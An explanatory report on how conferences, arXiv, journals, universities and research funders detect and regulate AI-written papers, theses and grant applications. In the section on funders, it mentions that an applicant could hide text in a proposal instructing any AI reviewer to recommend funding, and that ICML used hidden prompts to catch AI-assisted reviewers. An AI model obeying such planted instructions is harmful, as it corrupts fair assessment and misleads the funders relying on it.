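These authors ordinarily could not appeal. Another 123 papers scored between 80% and 90%, and their authors had until 15 June 2026 to show that they had followed the rule. They had to provide a version history that included the paper before AI edited it, just after the largest AI edits, and in its final form. They also had to show that the AI hadn't added any substantive ideas and that a person had checked its changes. Providing this evidence would be easy for an author who wrote the whole paper in an online editor, but much harder for one who had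 overwritten each draft with the next.

To test the detector, the chairs took passages from ten papers that predated ChatGPT and had an LLM edit or rewrite them in twelve ways. The detector flagged none of the passages with permitted edits, but the sample was small. A detector that wrongly flagged one such passage in ten would still have about a one-in-three chance of flagging none of ten. A whole paper is less likely to be wrongly flagged than a single passage, because nearly all of its passages have to be flagged before it scores 90%. However, if an author polished every paragraph in the same way, the detector could flag them all.

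| Body | Evidence | Human check | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICLR 2026, papers | Invented references | At least three people | Desk rejection, with appeal |
| ICLR 2026, reviews | Two detectors agree that AI wrote the whole review | Area chair judges its quality | Removal from the reviewer pool after repeated flags |
| ICML 2026, reviews | Two hidden phrases appear in the review | A person inspects every flag | Review deleted and the reviewer's own papers rejected |
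| NeurIPS 2026, position papers | Detector score, sometimes with other evidence | Chairs set the thresholds and review appeals | Desk rejection or a request for drafts |
| arXiv, since May 2026 | Invented references or leftover chatbot phrases | Staff and volunteer moderators | One-year suspension |

### arXiv's restrictions since October 2025

Preprint servers can't rely on reviewers to stop poor papers. On 31 October 2025, arXiv announced in *Attention Authors* that its computer science section would accept review articles and position papers only after a journal or conference had peer-reviewed and accepted them. HKUST Library's *GenAI & LLMs in Scholarly Publications* quotes arXiv's explanation that submissions had increased everywhere, especially in computer science. arXiv presumably started with these types of article because an LLM can write them without running any experiments.

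In May 2026, arXiv announced a one-year ban for authors who submit unchecked LLM output, after which all their papers would have to pass peer review before being posted. In July, arXiv's scientific director, Sigurdsson, described milder terms to CERN Courier. Suspended authors can ask for reinstatement after a year, and arXiv requires prior peer review only in some cases, typically for three papers.

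arXiv finds suspect papers with a detection algorithm and through complaints from readers. It normally holds all the co-authors responsible, but only if they agreed to be listed. Authors who add someone without permission may be reported to their university. If a member of a collaboration of thousands posts a bad paper, arXiv leaves the main punishment to the collaboration rather than suspending everyone, though it may suspend that person as well.

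Research-integrity experts welcomed the ban but told Times Higher Education that it might be impossible to enforce at scale. Sigurdsson says many tools are possible, but they take a lot of work to test and install, and they soon go out of date because AI improves and users adapt to arXiv's measures.

On 1 October 2026, arXiv tightened its limit on submissions to two new ones a month per author, with no more than three under consideration at once. The limit applies whether or not an author uses AI. Boboris describes it as a stopgap while arXiv improves its moderation, and says that September's submissions generated almost 9,000 support tickets. Submissions still rose in October, to about 42,000, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). One month is too short to judge the policy, and submissions might have risen even more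 without it. But the increase suggests that a few very prolific authors aren't the main source of the growth.

### Should editors look for AI or only for bad papers?

Munger argued on 4 December 2026 that editors should reject bad AI-generated articles for their poor quality. They could desk-reject a paper because its prose isn't up to academic standards, without mentioning AI. He estimated that sending a paper to reviewers takes about 20 times as long as desk-rejecting it, not counting the reviewers' time. Editors can already do this, so they wouldn't need a publisher's permission, a detector or proof of who wrote the text.

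Some evidence suggests that judging papers on quality already filters out much AI text. *Organization Science*, a management journal whose submissions have risen 42% since ChatGPT appeared, reviewed its past decisions. According to Newport's *Easy is Overrated*, its editors desk-rejected nearly 70% of papers that used AI heavily and 44% of those written without it. They eventually accepted 3.2% of papers with heavy AI use, compared with 12% of those with little. The editors didn't know the papers' AI scores when they made these decisions.

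Since 28 August 2026, TMLR has required papers to communicate their findings clearly to readers, and it expects that papers generated almost entirely by current AI systems will usually fail to do so. Munger allows authors to use AI at every stage in a special issue of his own journal, as long as they verify the output and it is good.

Supporters of screening can reply that this works only while AI writes badly. *The Age of Academic Slop is Upon Us* reports that the desk-rejection rate at a political science journal rose to 75%, but the workload increased only slightly because the bad AI papers were easy to recognize. The editor who wrote it worries about what will happen when competent political scientists use LLMs to produce publishable papers in large numbers.

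The philosopher Peter Singer, who co-edits the *Journal of Controversial Ideas*, would probably welcome some of those papers. In *why reject the best?* (2026), he asks what a journal would lose by publishing an AI-written article that meets its standards and discloses how it was written. A journal that, like BJPS, sees philosophy as something people do for one another could name a loss, but a journal of drug trials might not be able to. A journal that agreed with Singer would still have to find reviewers for all these papers.

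Judging prose can also put honest authors at a disadvantage, because a researcher who follows a ban on AI polishing and submits awkward English may look worse than one who breaks it. Editors also make mistakes when they judge a paper in 15 minutes. Reiter thinks they are more likely to reject unusual or interdisciplinary papers than routine ones, although the unusual ones may be more useful.

Screening every submission would be more consistent than rejecting bad prose and, unlike it, would help to enforce disclosure rules. Munger himself thinks that clear rules nobody enforces are worse than unclear ones, because the least scrupulous authors get ahead, and he considers it plausible that journals should run every article through Pangram for now. Each journal could then decide what score to accept. He also warns editors that outsiders can scan published papers anyway, and that a public ranking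 could place their journal among those with the most AI text.

The objections to screening are mostly practical. Many of the flagged authors would have used AI only to polish their English, and some might not have used it at all. The results also depend heavily on the settings, as NeurIPS found. Munger's colleague Drew Dimmery fears that once journals build a commercial detector into their procedures, they will keep using it even as it becomes less useful.

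Judging papers on quality alone is easiest to defend at desk rejection, because an editor can turn down a weak paper without proving misconduct and the author can submit it elsewhere. But weak prose can't justify a retraction or a one-year ban. For those, journals need evidence that the author can examine and answer, such as an invented reference or a false declaration. A detector score can help editors find papers to check, but it isn't strong enough to be the only evidence.

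Neither approach does much about the number of papers. Some organizations, including arXiv, have therefore limited how many each author can submit. TMLR's limit, in force since 1 July 2026, depends on the number of co-authors. Someone who writes alone can submit two papers a year, while someone whose papers all have nine authors can submit nine. Active reviewers can submit twice as many. Dividing the allowance strictly by the number of authors would have encouraged people to add names to submit more.

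*Submission policies for ICLR 2027* limits each author to 20 papers, or to one if their papers have no author qualified to review. In 2026, about 20% of submissions had no qualified reviewer among their authors, and those that went to full review were accepted about half as often as papers with an author on the programme committee. ICLR admits that the one-paper limit may hurt established researchers from other fields and tempt newcomers to offer co-authorship to senior colleagues who did none of the work.

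Critics say all these measures treat authors as the problem. The education journal *Learning, Media and Technology* expects more than 2,000 submissions in 2026, and its editors proposed remedies aimed mainly at individuals. Belshaw (2026), in *What we talk about when we talk about LLM-assisted journal articles*, calls this "punching down" and would rather the editors had criticized publishers and the pressure to publish. Reiter, who defends desk rejection, also blames that pressure. He says early-career researchers are told they need a certain number of papers to start or finish a doctorate or get a good job, so a few lucky acceptances can make it worthwhile to send out dozens of AI-written manuscripts.

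## What do universities do about AI in theses and staff research?

A doctoral degree certifies that the candidate can do research, so a university needs to know more about how a thesis was written than a journal editor needs to know about a paper. Many universities let candidates use AI if they declare it. Others leave the decision to supervisors, and some in China limit the share of a thesis that a detector may attribute to AI. When a member of staff uses AI to write a paper, the university may also have to decide whether that was research misconduct. Under US federal rules, undisclosed AI writing isn't misconduct by itself, and a hallucinated reference usually isn't either.

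### Declarations and approval

In Finland, Tampere University (2025) applies the same principles to doctoral theses as to any other research. Its guidance, last updated on 31 March 2026, allows candidates to use AI but requires them to report it, so that readers can assess how it may have affected the reliability of the results.

The University of Adelaide requires research students to record which AI programs they used, when, and with what prompts. Supervisors and examiners with concerns can ask to see these records, according to *Gen AI strategies for research training* (2025), a collection of examples from TEQSA, Australia's higher-education regulator. Monash University tells thesis examiners what candidates must declare and asks them to take the declarations into account, but forbids examiners to use AI to write their reports.

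Candidates can still lie or forget. In Times Higher Education's *Universities’ AI safeguards promote ‘enforcement illusion’* (2025), Australian researchers call such instructions "essentially unenforceable" and warn that they can disadvantage students who follow them. Their criticism is about assessment in general and applies less to theses, because a supervisor who reads drafts for three or four years is much more likely than a coursework marker to notice a chapter that the candidate can't explain.

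Some universities rely on supervisors more directly. The University of Toronto's School of Graduate Studies, in guidance from July 2023, told students to get written approval from their supervisor and committee before using generative AI in a thesis. A supervisor can allow a chatbot for debugging code and forbid it for interpreting interviews, a distinction that would be hard to write into a university-wide rule. But two candidates in the same department may get opposite answers, and a candidate whose supervisor dislikes AI has a reason not to ask. TEQSA, Australia's higher education regulator, suggests that the student and supervisor sign an agreement on AI use at the start of the degree.

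On 15 December 2025, in *Artificial Intelligence Use in Dissertations, Theses and Capstones*, the University at Buffalo in New York told every graduate programme to adopt its own AI policy by fall 2026. The policies must suit the discipline and still require original research, and programmes must publish them on their websites and in student handbooks, according to the university's later guidance. Candidates in the same programme should then be subject to the same rules.

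In November 2024, Fudan University in Shanghai barred AI from key stages of research such as study design and data analysis, with disciplinary action for violations, according to Asia News Network's *Artificial intelligence usage on student theses debated in Chinese universities*. The ban also covered thesis writing, according to CGTN (2025). Fudan published broader guidelines on AI in teaching and student research in January 2026.

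### Limits on a thesis's "AI rate"

At least 15 Chinese universities announced in 2024 that they would measure the share of AI-generated text in theses, according to Sixth Tone. In May of that year, Tianjin University of Science and Technology decided to warn undergraduates if a detector attributed 40% or more of their thesis to AI, and to make them revise it. Two journalism schools, in Beijing and Shanghai, asked students to identify the AI-generated text themselves. In mid-2024, they told students to mark it in red and keep it to 20% of an assignment (China Daily).

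More universities set limits on AI-detector scores in 2026. The table draws on a notice that Lanzhou University of Finance and Economics issued on 23 October 2025, undergraduate rules from a state television report in Huanqiu's *毕业论文将检测AIGC率 今后该如何界定使用边界?* (2026), and a notice from Beijing Normal University (2026).

| University | Theses | Highest permitted AI rate |
|---|---|---|
| Lanzhou University of Finance and Economics, from January 2026 | Doctoral | 15% |
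| | Full-time master's | 20% |
| | Part-time master's | 25% |
| Sichuan University, 2026 | Undergraduate, humanities | 20% |
| | Undergraduate, science, engineering and medicine | 15% |
| Nanjing University of Aeronautics and Astronautics, 2026 | Undergraduate | 40%, with expert review above it |
| Beijing Normal University, March 2026 | Undergraduate | None, although every thesis is tested |

The Lanzhou university also forbids candidates from using AI to generate their core arguments, main data, analysis, experimental design or conclusions. That rule can't be enforced with a percentage, because a thesis with a rate of 10% passes even if a chatbot wrote the conclusions. Candidates who only used AI to polish the literature review still fail if their rate is 30%.

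At Lanzhou University of Finance and Economics, candidates who exceed the limit must revise their theses and have them tested again. The university tested 1,048 theses in the first half of 2026, and the 23 that failed the AI check all passed after revision (*2026年上半年研究生学位论文评查情况通报*, 2026). Some of these candidates may have replaced a chatbot's paragraphs with their own, and others may have reworded their own paragraphs until the score fell, but the second score would not distinguish between them.

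Someone who wrote a thesis without AI but gets a high AI-detection score can lower the score only by changing prose that had nothing wrong with it. One student, who felt she was being "punished for writing too well", told Scroll.in that her score stayed above 50% after she reworked her arguments and swapped words. She then replaced full stops with commas, which lowered the score by over 20% but made her sentences ramble.

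Other students pay for repeated tests. Hu and Zhang (2026), in *Universities’ AI Detection Thresholds Draw Student Complaints Over False Positives*, interviewed dozens of students from the class of 2026. One postgraduate spent 780 yuan (about $110) on revisions and retests after descriptions of original experiments triggered the detector. Some students removed technical terms, which lowered their scores but made their theses harder to read. A law graduate said that supervisors rarely suggest substantive changes to a final draft because even a small edit could push its score over the limit.

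The limit can lead students to use more AI. A final-year student interviewed for the television report had used AI to find and add some theoretical material, and her thesis scored 56%. The detector gave 97% to a project plan and timetable she had worked out with her team. She then asked an AI tool to make the text less logical and more colloquial, which lowered the score to 0% but presumably left the final thesis with more AI writing than the version that failed.

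These are students' own accounts, and nobody can check how each thesis was written. There is also evidence that the percentages are wrong for people who do use AI. Times Higher Education's *‘Inconsistent’ AI detection ‘should prompt assessment rethink’* (2026) describes a test on 81 essays which suggests that Turnitin's detector may overstate light AI use and understate heavy use. Hu and Zhang submitted an article written entirely by the chatbot DeepSeek to several detectors, and one rated it 0% AI.

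A more popular but weaker criticism is that detectors gave high AI rates to famous works such as Liu Cixin's story *The Wandering Earth*, according to reports repeated by the Fujian newspaper 智慧海都 (2025). These works were probably in the LLMs' training data, a known cause of false positives that doesn't apply to a new thesis.

Legal scholars object to how universities use AI-detection scores. China's law on academic degrees lets a university withhold or revoke a degree for ghostwriting. Wang (2026), in *AIGC检测介入学位论文AI代写的技术审视与法理反思*, writes that universities generally count AI ghostwriting as misconduct and use results from outside detection companies as their main benchmark. Liu Xudong (2026) argues that universities shouldn't treat all AI involvement in theses as misconduct. The paper distinguishes four kinds that a single percentage can't separate, from light help with form to generating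 the content.

Li Xin, a deputy head of academic affairs at the Nanjing university, defends testing as a way to protect basic academic standards. The university set its limit at 40% because detectors are still inaccurate, and it doesn't fail a thesis on the score alone. Experts read the theses that exceed the limit and question the students. A 40% limit wrongly flags fewer honest students than a 15% limit, but it also lets through more AI text.

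Beijing Normal University's notice of 11 March 2026 requires undergraduates to label or declare any AI use and submit their theses for testing. It describes the result as a probability that has technical limitations and is not a basis for judging originality. This seems the most defensible way to use a detector on a thesis, because a supervisor can ask about a high score without the student having to rewrite good sentences. But the supervisor may have little evidence to show the student. Li Tong, a professor at Renmin University, told China Youth Daily in November 2026 about a student with a score of 70% who asked which sentences were AI and what the evidence was.

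### Why some universities switched off Turnitin's detector

Many universities already used Turnitin to check for plagiarism when the company added an AI detector in April 2023. Their decisions to keep the detector or switch it off have mostly applied to all student writing, including coursework.

Vanderbilt University in Tennessee disabled the detector that August. It noted in *Guidance on AI Detection and Why We're Disabling Turnitin's AI Detector* (2023) that it had sent Turnitin 75,000 papers in 2022. At Turnitin's claimed false positive rate of 1%, the detector could have wrongly flagged about 750 of them. Vanderbilt also complained that Turnitin had given customers less than 24 hours' notice and no insight into how the tool works.

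The University of Waterloo in Canada also stopped using Turnitin's AI detector in September 2025. In staff tests, the detector had more than once labelled human writing 100% AI-generated. In *Discontinuing use of AI detection functionality in Turnitin* (2025), the university also cited the detector's cost and research on bias against students whose first language isn't English.

These arguments depend on how accurate detectors are, and the best ones have improved since 2023. If the false positive rate Pangram claims for its latest version is right, it would wrongly flag about three of Vanderbilt's 75,000 papers. But Pangram is a different product from Turnitin's, and even a very accurate detector may flag writing that a student only polished with AI.

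Two Australian universities turned off their AI detectors for reasons that would hold even if the detectors made no mistakes. Curtin University disabled its detector on all campuses on 1 January 2026 but kept the plagiarism check. In *Update on Turnitin AI-Detection Tool* (2025), it said it wanted to foster trust and make its assessments secure and fair. The University of New England switched its detector off on 18 February 2026 because it now lets students use AI freely in learning tasks and tests what they know under controlled conditions. This approach leaves little use for a detector in coursework, but it is harder to apply to theses, which can't be written under exam conditions.

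Other universities keep the detector as one source of evidence. Austin Peay State University's *Generative AI Resources* tells staff who want to check for AI to use Turnitin, but only as part of a review that includes talking to the student. Australian universities that still used detectors told the ABC that they never treated a result as the only evidence of misconduct. Mark Bassett, who is responsible for academic integrity and AI at Charles Sturt University, called the tools a "lazy" alternative to redesigning courses. He thinks the tools let university leaders tell the regulator they have acted.

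That regulator, TEQSA, advised universities in September 2025 not to make detection their main investment. In *Enacting assessment reform in a time of artificial intelligence* (2025), it called detecting AI use with certainty "all but impossible". It said universities could permit AI within limits, set tasks where it is irrelevant, or supervise students directly. It warned that permitting any AI use in a task usually means permitting it for the whole task. In the June 2026 version, TEQSA stresses that its advice isn't meant to be prescriptive, so Australian universities can still use detectors.

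### Drafts, records and oral examinations

Universities can also ask candidates to show how they worked. Xiamen University Tan Kah Kee College introduced such a system in December 2025, before it had decided whether to use an AI detector. Students declare their AI use, keep records of it and can report to their supervisor as they finish each part of the thesis. The college says departments may also ask about the argument or where the data came from.

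A word processor's version history can show whether a chapter grew over several months or appeared in a single paste. Curtin University recommends a Grammarly tool that records how a student writes a document. These records help candidates who kept the tool running and worked in one file. They are less useful to someone who drafts on paper, so missing records are poor evidence of cheating. Complete records don't rule out cheating either, because a candidate can slowly retype a chatbot's chapter.

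Oral examinations are harder to evade. According to TEQSA, the University of Southern Queensland requires doctoral students who started after January 2024 to give an oral defence when it confirms their candidature and another in the final examination. Australian examiners have traditionally judged doctorates from the written thesis alone, so this is a bigger change there than it would be in Britain, where an oral examination is standard. Murdoch University has also planned oral examinations to check that work is authentic.

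If a doctoral candidate had written up the drug trial, an examiner could ask why the thesis reports "readmissions" when the hospital recorded every return, including evening visits to the emergency department. A candidate who knows the data would quickly see the mistake, whether or not a chatbot introduced it. Nihar Shah's conversations with authors took too long for a journal that receives thousands of papers, but a university examines each doctorate only once and already appoints examiners to read it.

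An oral examination tests whether candidates understand the work rather than whether they wrote it. A candidate could have a chatbot write the literature review, then study it until they could defend every sentence. A university that cares mainly about research ability may accept this, but one that forbids AI drafting needs another way to enforce its rule. An examination at the end also comes late for a candidate who has relied on AI for years, so TEQSA recommends oral checks at key points during the degree.

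### Guidance for research staff

Universities have written more about AI for students than for researchers. *Review and Analysis of UK Institutional Guidance for Artificial Intelligence Use* (Uttley, 2026) examined what 44 UK universities had published. At 27 of them, the guidance focused on teaching and student assessment, and only 12 had separate rules or guidance for research. Some universities may have internal documents that the review couldn't include.

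Universities that had guidance agreed that AI can't be an author and that researchers are responsible for what it produces, but they differed on what researchers should disclose. Some wanted a full account of tools, prompts and outputs, while others accepted a brief acknowledgement. Some required disclosure only when AI helped with interpretation or analysis, while others required it for anything beyond basic proofreading. Many prohibited AI detectors because they considered the tools unreliable.

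*Generative artificial intelligence for academic research* (Ganguly, Johri and colleagues, 2025) found that US universities place the burden of compliance on individual researchers. The University of Arizona's *Generative AI in Research* is unusually specific about what this involves. It recommends a scheme in which researchers must disclose AI drafting, translation and data analysis, may choose whether to disclose grammar edits, and needn't disclose a suggested word or phrase. It also tells them to keep all chat logs in case somebody questions the work.

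### When AI use becomes research misconduct

A university that investigates misconduct in US federally funded health research must follow a regulation that the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) revised in 2024. The new requirements have applied since 1 January 2026, according to HHS's *Public Health Service Policies on Research Misconduct* (2024). HHS's Office of Research Integrity (ORI), which oversees these cases, released guidance on generative AI on 14 August 2026. *The Research Integrity Challenge Behind ORI’s New AI Guidance* (2026), an analysis by the consulting firm Ankura, notes that the guidance creates no separate offence of AI misconduct and leaves the legal standard unchanged.

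Investigators first have to find fabrication, falsification or plagiarism. Fabrication means making up data or results and recording or reporting them. A researcher who has a chatbot invent outcomes for 200 patients and reports them as real has fabricated data, just as if they had made up the numbers themselves. The policy of the National Science Foundation, another federal funder, explicitly covers misconduct committed "directly or through the use or assistance of" AI tools, as quoted in Ohio State University's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Research Guidelines*.

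Falsification means manipulating research materials or processes, or changing or omitting data, so that the record no longer represents the research accurately. AI can do this without the researcher noticing, as in ORI's example of a smartphone camera that automatically alters pictures. The University of Arizona explains that if a generative AI tool changes research data, the researcher must prove that it was an honest error.

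US federal rules define plagiarism as taking another person's ideas, processes, results or words without giving appropriate credit. Because a chatbot isn't a person, copying its text isn't plagiarism under this definition unless the text reproduces somebody else's work. Holden Thorp of *Science* counted ChatGPT's own text as plagiarized. AACOM's *Policy on Faculty and Preceptor Use of Generative AI in Research*, a template for US osteopathic medical colleges, similarly treats pasting AI text without attribution as plagiarism and research misconduct. A college can adopt that rule for its own staff, but breaking it wouldn't by itself justify a federal finding of misconduct.

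Ideas are harder to trace than sentences because plagiarism software compares wording. A chatbot may suggest a hypothesis drawn from an obscure thesis, and the software would find nothing. A May 2026 commentary by researchers from Northwestern University and the National Institutes of Health (NIH) discusses this problem and holds scientists responsible for proper attribution, according to Northwestern University's *Policing Plagiarism of Ideas in Generative AI-Assisted Research Writing* (2026). ORI likewise expects researchers to find out whether an AI system's text or ideas came from someone else.

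The conduct must also depart significantly from the accepted practices of the relevant research community, and the researcher must have acted intentionally, knowingly or recklessly. Acting recklessly means being indifferent to a known risk. The author who missed the change from "returned to hospital" to "readmissions" misreported a result but probably made an honest mistake. Someone who knew the chatbot had altered findings before and submitted its next version unread would have a much weaker defence.

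This requirement protects careful people, but an investigation that depends on a researcher's state of mind can do little about errors nobody meant to make, however many reach the literature. Spector-Bagdady, in *The Need for Prospective Integrity Standards for the Use of Generative AI*, expects generative AI to increase unintentional fabrication, falsification and plagiarism. Standards that tell researchers in advance what to check could prevent some of these errors, and would make it harder for a researcher to argue later that the risk was unknown.

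Finally, the university has to prove its case by a preponderance of the evidence, meaning that misconduct is more likely than not. According to ORI, the case must rest on more than AI detectors. Even a perfect detector couldn't establish misconduct by showing that a chatbot wrote a paper, because AI-generated text isn't fabrication, falsification or plagiarism. Lab records, purchase receipts and image files are more useful because they can show whether the experiment happened as reported. Knowingly destroying such records after learning of an allegation is evidence of misconduct.

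ORI doesn't require universities to have an AI policy, though it says one may help the committees that judge these cases. Without a policy, a committee has to work out what a field accepts while practice is changing. It would struggle to call using AI to polish prose a significant departure from accepted practice, because so many researchers do it, but it could more easily say that of inventing patients, which no field accepts.

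### Invented references and undisclosed use

ORI points out that fabrication concerns data or results, and a hallucinated reference is often neither. If the drug-trial paper cites a nonexistent study to support its dose, that citation may fall outside the definition. In a literature review, however, the references can themselves be the data, so a review that counts 40 trials, three of which don't exist, could contain fabricated evidence.

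The two can be hard to tell apart. An author who cites a nonexistent trial and adds that it found the dose safe has arguably reported a made-up result, even in an ordinary introduction. In May 2026, three months before ORI released its guidance, NIH (2026) listed hallucinated references among the uses of AI that can raise misconduct concerns. Under ORI's guidance, many such cases won't meet the federal definition of misconduct. arXiv can still suspend the author for a year, because its rule covers unchecked AI output rather than fabricated data.

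Failing to disclose AI use isn't enough for a federal finding of misconduct either. But if AI produced or processed the data, leaving that out of the methods section or describing it inaccurately may be evidence of fabrication or falsification, because readers will believe the data came from somewhere else. ORI recommends naming any generative AI tool used in the research, the manuscript or the grant application. Disclosure can help an accused researcher, but it doesn't excuse a practice that the field rejects. A paper that states that a chatbot filled in missing patient outcomes could still lead to a finding of misconduct.

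European researchers face a broader rule, the *European Code of Conduct for Research Integrity*, which ALLEA, the federation of European academies, revised in 2023. The code also defines research misconduct as fabrication, falsification and plagiarism, but it separately lists other unacceptable practices, including hiding the use of AI in creating content or drafting publications. The same list includes inaccurate citation, so an invented reference violates the code whether or not it counts as data.

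The code isn't a law, and national bodies and universities decide how to investigate and punish violations. It doesn't treat every practice on the second list as seriously as fabrication. Still, a researcher in Europe who hides that a chatbot drafted a discussion section has broken the code, even if every sentence is accurate. A researcher in the US who did the same would not have committed federal research misconduct on that ground alone, but the journal could retract the paper and the university could discipline the researcher under its own rules.

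## What do research funders allow in grant applications?

Most large funders let researchers use AI to prepare applications as long as a person takes responsibility for the content. NIH is the main exception. Since September 2025, it has refused applications that AI "substantially developed" and accepted no more than six applications a year from any one investigator. Funders can make their AI rules stricter than the rules on research misconduct because they can reject applications for much less serious reasons and attach conditions to their money. Funders in several countries face a rapid rise in applications. AI has probably contributed to this rise, but nobody has shown how much.

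### Rules for applicants

Suppose the drug trial's researcher is applying for a grant to run it. They write notes on what earlier trials found and why patients need another, have a chatbot turn the notes into a three-page background section, and then correct the chatbot's text.

UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the UK's main public research funder, forbids applicants to generate an application or a section of one "without human involvement", according to its *Use of generative artificial intelligence in application preparation and assessment* as it stood on 22 July 2026. UKRI would probably accept this section of the report, because a person supplied the notes and checked the draft. It expects applicants to disclose substantive uses of AI, such as developing hypotheses or generating an abstract. They needn't disclose using AI to translate text, improve their English or reduce the word count.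 Drafting a section from notes is on neither list, but it is closer to the substantive uses. UKRI says disclosure won't affect the assessment, and it forbids assessors to speculate about whether an applicant used AI.

UKRI also belongs to a group of British funders that revised their common position in June 2026. That position, set out in Wellcome's *Funders joint statement*, contains the same ban on sections generated without human involvement. It goes further than UKRI's own policy by calling it best practice to acknowledge any AI output, but it lets each funder set its own requirements. Wellcome, a medical research charity, requires applicants to disclose substantive AI use on the application form. According to Wellcome's *Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence (AI) in our grant application process*, it uses the answers only for monitoring.

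The European Research Council (ERC), which funds frontier research across Europe, treats help from AI much like help from other people. Its position (ERC, 2023; last updated 25 March 2026) accepts that researchers use both for ideas, literature searches, revisions and translations, but the author keeps "full and sole authorship responsibilities". It doesn't ask applicants to disclose this help. The ERC therefore doesn't have to work out who wrote which sentence, but its reviewers don't learn how an applicant arrived at the idea.

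The National Science Foundation's (NSF) *Notice to Research Community*, dated 14 December 2023, encourages applicants to say how much they used generative AI and how. A footnote extends this to any other content the applicant didn't develop, which would include a section written by a hired grant writer. NSF made disclosure voluntary because it wanted to learn how researchers use AI before adding paperwork.

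NSF has since changed its misconduct rules but apparently not this advice. Its *Policy Notice* (2025) expanded NSF's definition of misconduct to include misconduct committed through AI tools, effective 8 December 2025. In July 2026, NSF proposed replacing its whole guide to applications and awards. None of the changes that Cobb (2026) selected as most relevant in *NSF Proposes Sweeping Revision to PAPPG* concerns AI in applications. The new guide was still a draft in September, according to Neely (2026) in *FASEB Urges NSF to Revise Draft Financial Assistance Guidance*.

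The European Commission issues guidelines on generative AI for the whole European research system. It updated them on 8 May 2026, in a revision that *Commission publishes update of ERA Living Guidelines* (2026) describes as limited and technical. The new recommendations cover other people's use of AI in meetings and hidden prompts. An applicant could, for example, exploit reviewers who use AI by hiding text in a proposal that instructs any AI system reading it to recommend funding. ICML has used hidden prompts to catch reviewers using AI.

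Australia's two research councils revised their policies on 28 April 2026. The Australian Research Council (ARC) accepts that applicants may use AI to test ideas, improve language and summarise text. ARC (2026) considers the applicant to be the author of everything in the application and expects an account of AI use only when it asks for one. A senior official at the applicant's university must also certify that the people named in the application are responsible for its authorship and intellectual content. The university therefore has a reason to ask its researchers about their AI use even if ARC does not.

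The National Health and Medical Research Council (NHMRC) likewise permits AI as a support tool. NHMRC's *Revised policy on use of generative artificial intelligence in grant applications* (2026) tells users to enter only the information they need and to treat anything they enter as potentially public. This advice is especially sensible for applicants, because their applications describe research that a competitor could still do first.

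| Funder and date | Limit on applicants' use of AI | Disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| NIH, in force since September 2025 | No application or section "substantially developed" by AI | Recommended in May 2026 |
| NSF, December 2023 | No specific limit, but applicants answer for accuracy and authenticity | Encouraged |
| UKRI, as of July 2026 | No application or section generated without human involvement | Expected for substantive use |
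| ERC, updated March 2026 | No specific limit, but the author keeps sole responsibility | Not mentioned |
| ARC, April 2026 | AI should not compromise the applicant's intellectual contribution | When ARC asks |
| NHMRC, April 2026 | AI as a support tool | Not mentioned in the announcement |

Funders are stricter with reviewers than with applicants, partly because applications are confidential. NIH bars reviewers from using generative AI for their critiques, and NSF forbids them to upload any part of a proposal to a tool it hasn't approved. UKRI, ARC and NHMRC let reviewers use AI to polish the wording of their own reports, but not to judge the application for them. ERC (2026) adopted similar rules in March. According to Research Professional News' *Use of generative artificial intelligence by grant assessors could “compromise integrity”*, ARC had banned reviewers from using AI in 2023 after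 complaints, including one about a review that ended with "regenerate response", text left over from a chatbot's screen.

### What does "substantially developed by AI" mean?

According to Emory University's *Supporting Fairness and Originality in NIH Research Applications*, NIH announced its rule on AI on 17 July 2025 and has applied it to applications due from 25 September 2025. In the Federal Register version, NIH (2025) states that it will not consider applications to be the applicants' original ideas if they, or any of their sections, are "substantially developed by AI". Applicants may use AI for "limited aspects or in specific circumstances", but the notice doesn't list these.

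The notice is also unclear about whether "developed" refers to the ideas or the words. Its reasoning is about original ideas, so the background section of the drug-trial application could be acceptable, because the researcher decided what to argue and the chatbot wrote it up. But NIH says it will look for violations with technology that detects AI-generated content, and detectors mostly analyse wording. They could flag this researcher and miss one who took the whole hypothesis from a chatbot but wrote the text themselves.

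"Substantially" is just as vague. NIH gives no percentage and doesn't distinguish a section that states the hypothesis from one that describes the laboratory's equipment. An applicant who had a chatbot write the equipment description could therefore have a section "substantially developed by AI", even though few reviewers look for original ideas there.

In a May 2026 reminder, NIH and the Office of Research Integrity (ORI) said that researchers may use AI to edit or polish text if they follow the policies of their funder, journal and university. They also listed generating a complete application with AI as a concern if the result may contain incorrect, misleading or copied information. A section that a chatbot drafted and a researcher carefully corrected falls somewhere between these two cases. The University of Utah's *NIH Limits AI Use in Grant Proposals* describes the policy as "not an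 outright restriction" but advises researchers to be cautious about using AI to develop ideas or draft applications.

In the reminder, NIH also advises applicants to describe in the application which AI tools they used and how. Only applicants who used AI just to polish their English can disclose this safely, because reporting that a chatbot drafted the background section, for example, gives NIH a reason to refuse the application. UKRI promises that disclosure won't count against applicants, but NIH makes no such promise in the notice or the reminder.

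### Detection and penalties after an award

The notice doesn't name NIH's detector, give its threshold or say whether a person checks the result. As at journals, AI-polished text is likely to be the main problem. NIH now receives roughly 35,000 applications per review round. If applicants polished half of them with AI and the detector flagged a tenth of those, NIH would have 1,750 flagged applications that its own reminder appears to allow.

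NIH can also act after it has awarded the money. If it detects AI then, it may refer the case to ORI to determine whether there was misconduct. At the same time, it can refuse to cover costs, withhold future awards, suspend all or part of the grant, or end it. Read literally, this part of the notice applies to any detection of AI, not only to applications substantially developed by AI, though NIH presumably didn't intend to penalize applicants who used AI only to polish a paragraph. This part also sets no time limit, so NIH could test an application from 2026 with a detector from 2029.

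Many of these referrals would probably not lead to a finding of misconduct, because AI-generated text isn't misconduct in itself. But NIH can act before ORI finishes investigating, so a laboratory could lose its funding, and the staff who depended on it, in the meantime. UKRI's penalties are at least as severe, since they include an indefinite ban on applying and the return of unspent money. However, UKRI reserves them for cases in which an allegation of misconduct has been at least partly upheld.

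The cap on applications is much easier to enforce, because NIH only has to count them. Each investigator can submit up to six new, renewal, resubmission or revision applications in a calendar year, including those with several principal investigators. Training grants and conference grants are exempt. NIH introduced the cap after finding evidence that AI tools had enabled investigators to submit more than 40 different applications in a single round. Only 1.3% of applicants submitted more than six in 2024, according to NIH's *Apply Responsibly* (2025).

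The cap stops anyone from submitting 40 applications, whether or not AI wrote them, and it also stops the occasional researcher who would have written a seventh by hand. It can't do much to limit the total number of applications. If every investigator who used to submit one application a year submitted two, NIH would have twice as many from them to review, and none of them would have reached the limit. NIH has also proposed a cap on how many research project grants one person can hold at once, and in August 2026 it responded to comments on the proposal in *What We Heard From You Regarding the Proposed Cap* (2026).

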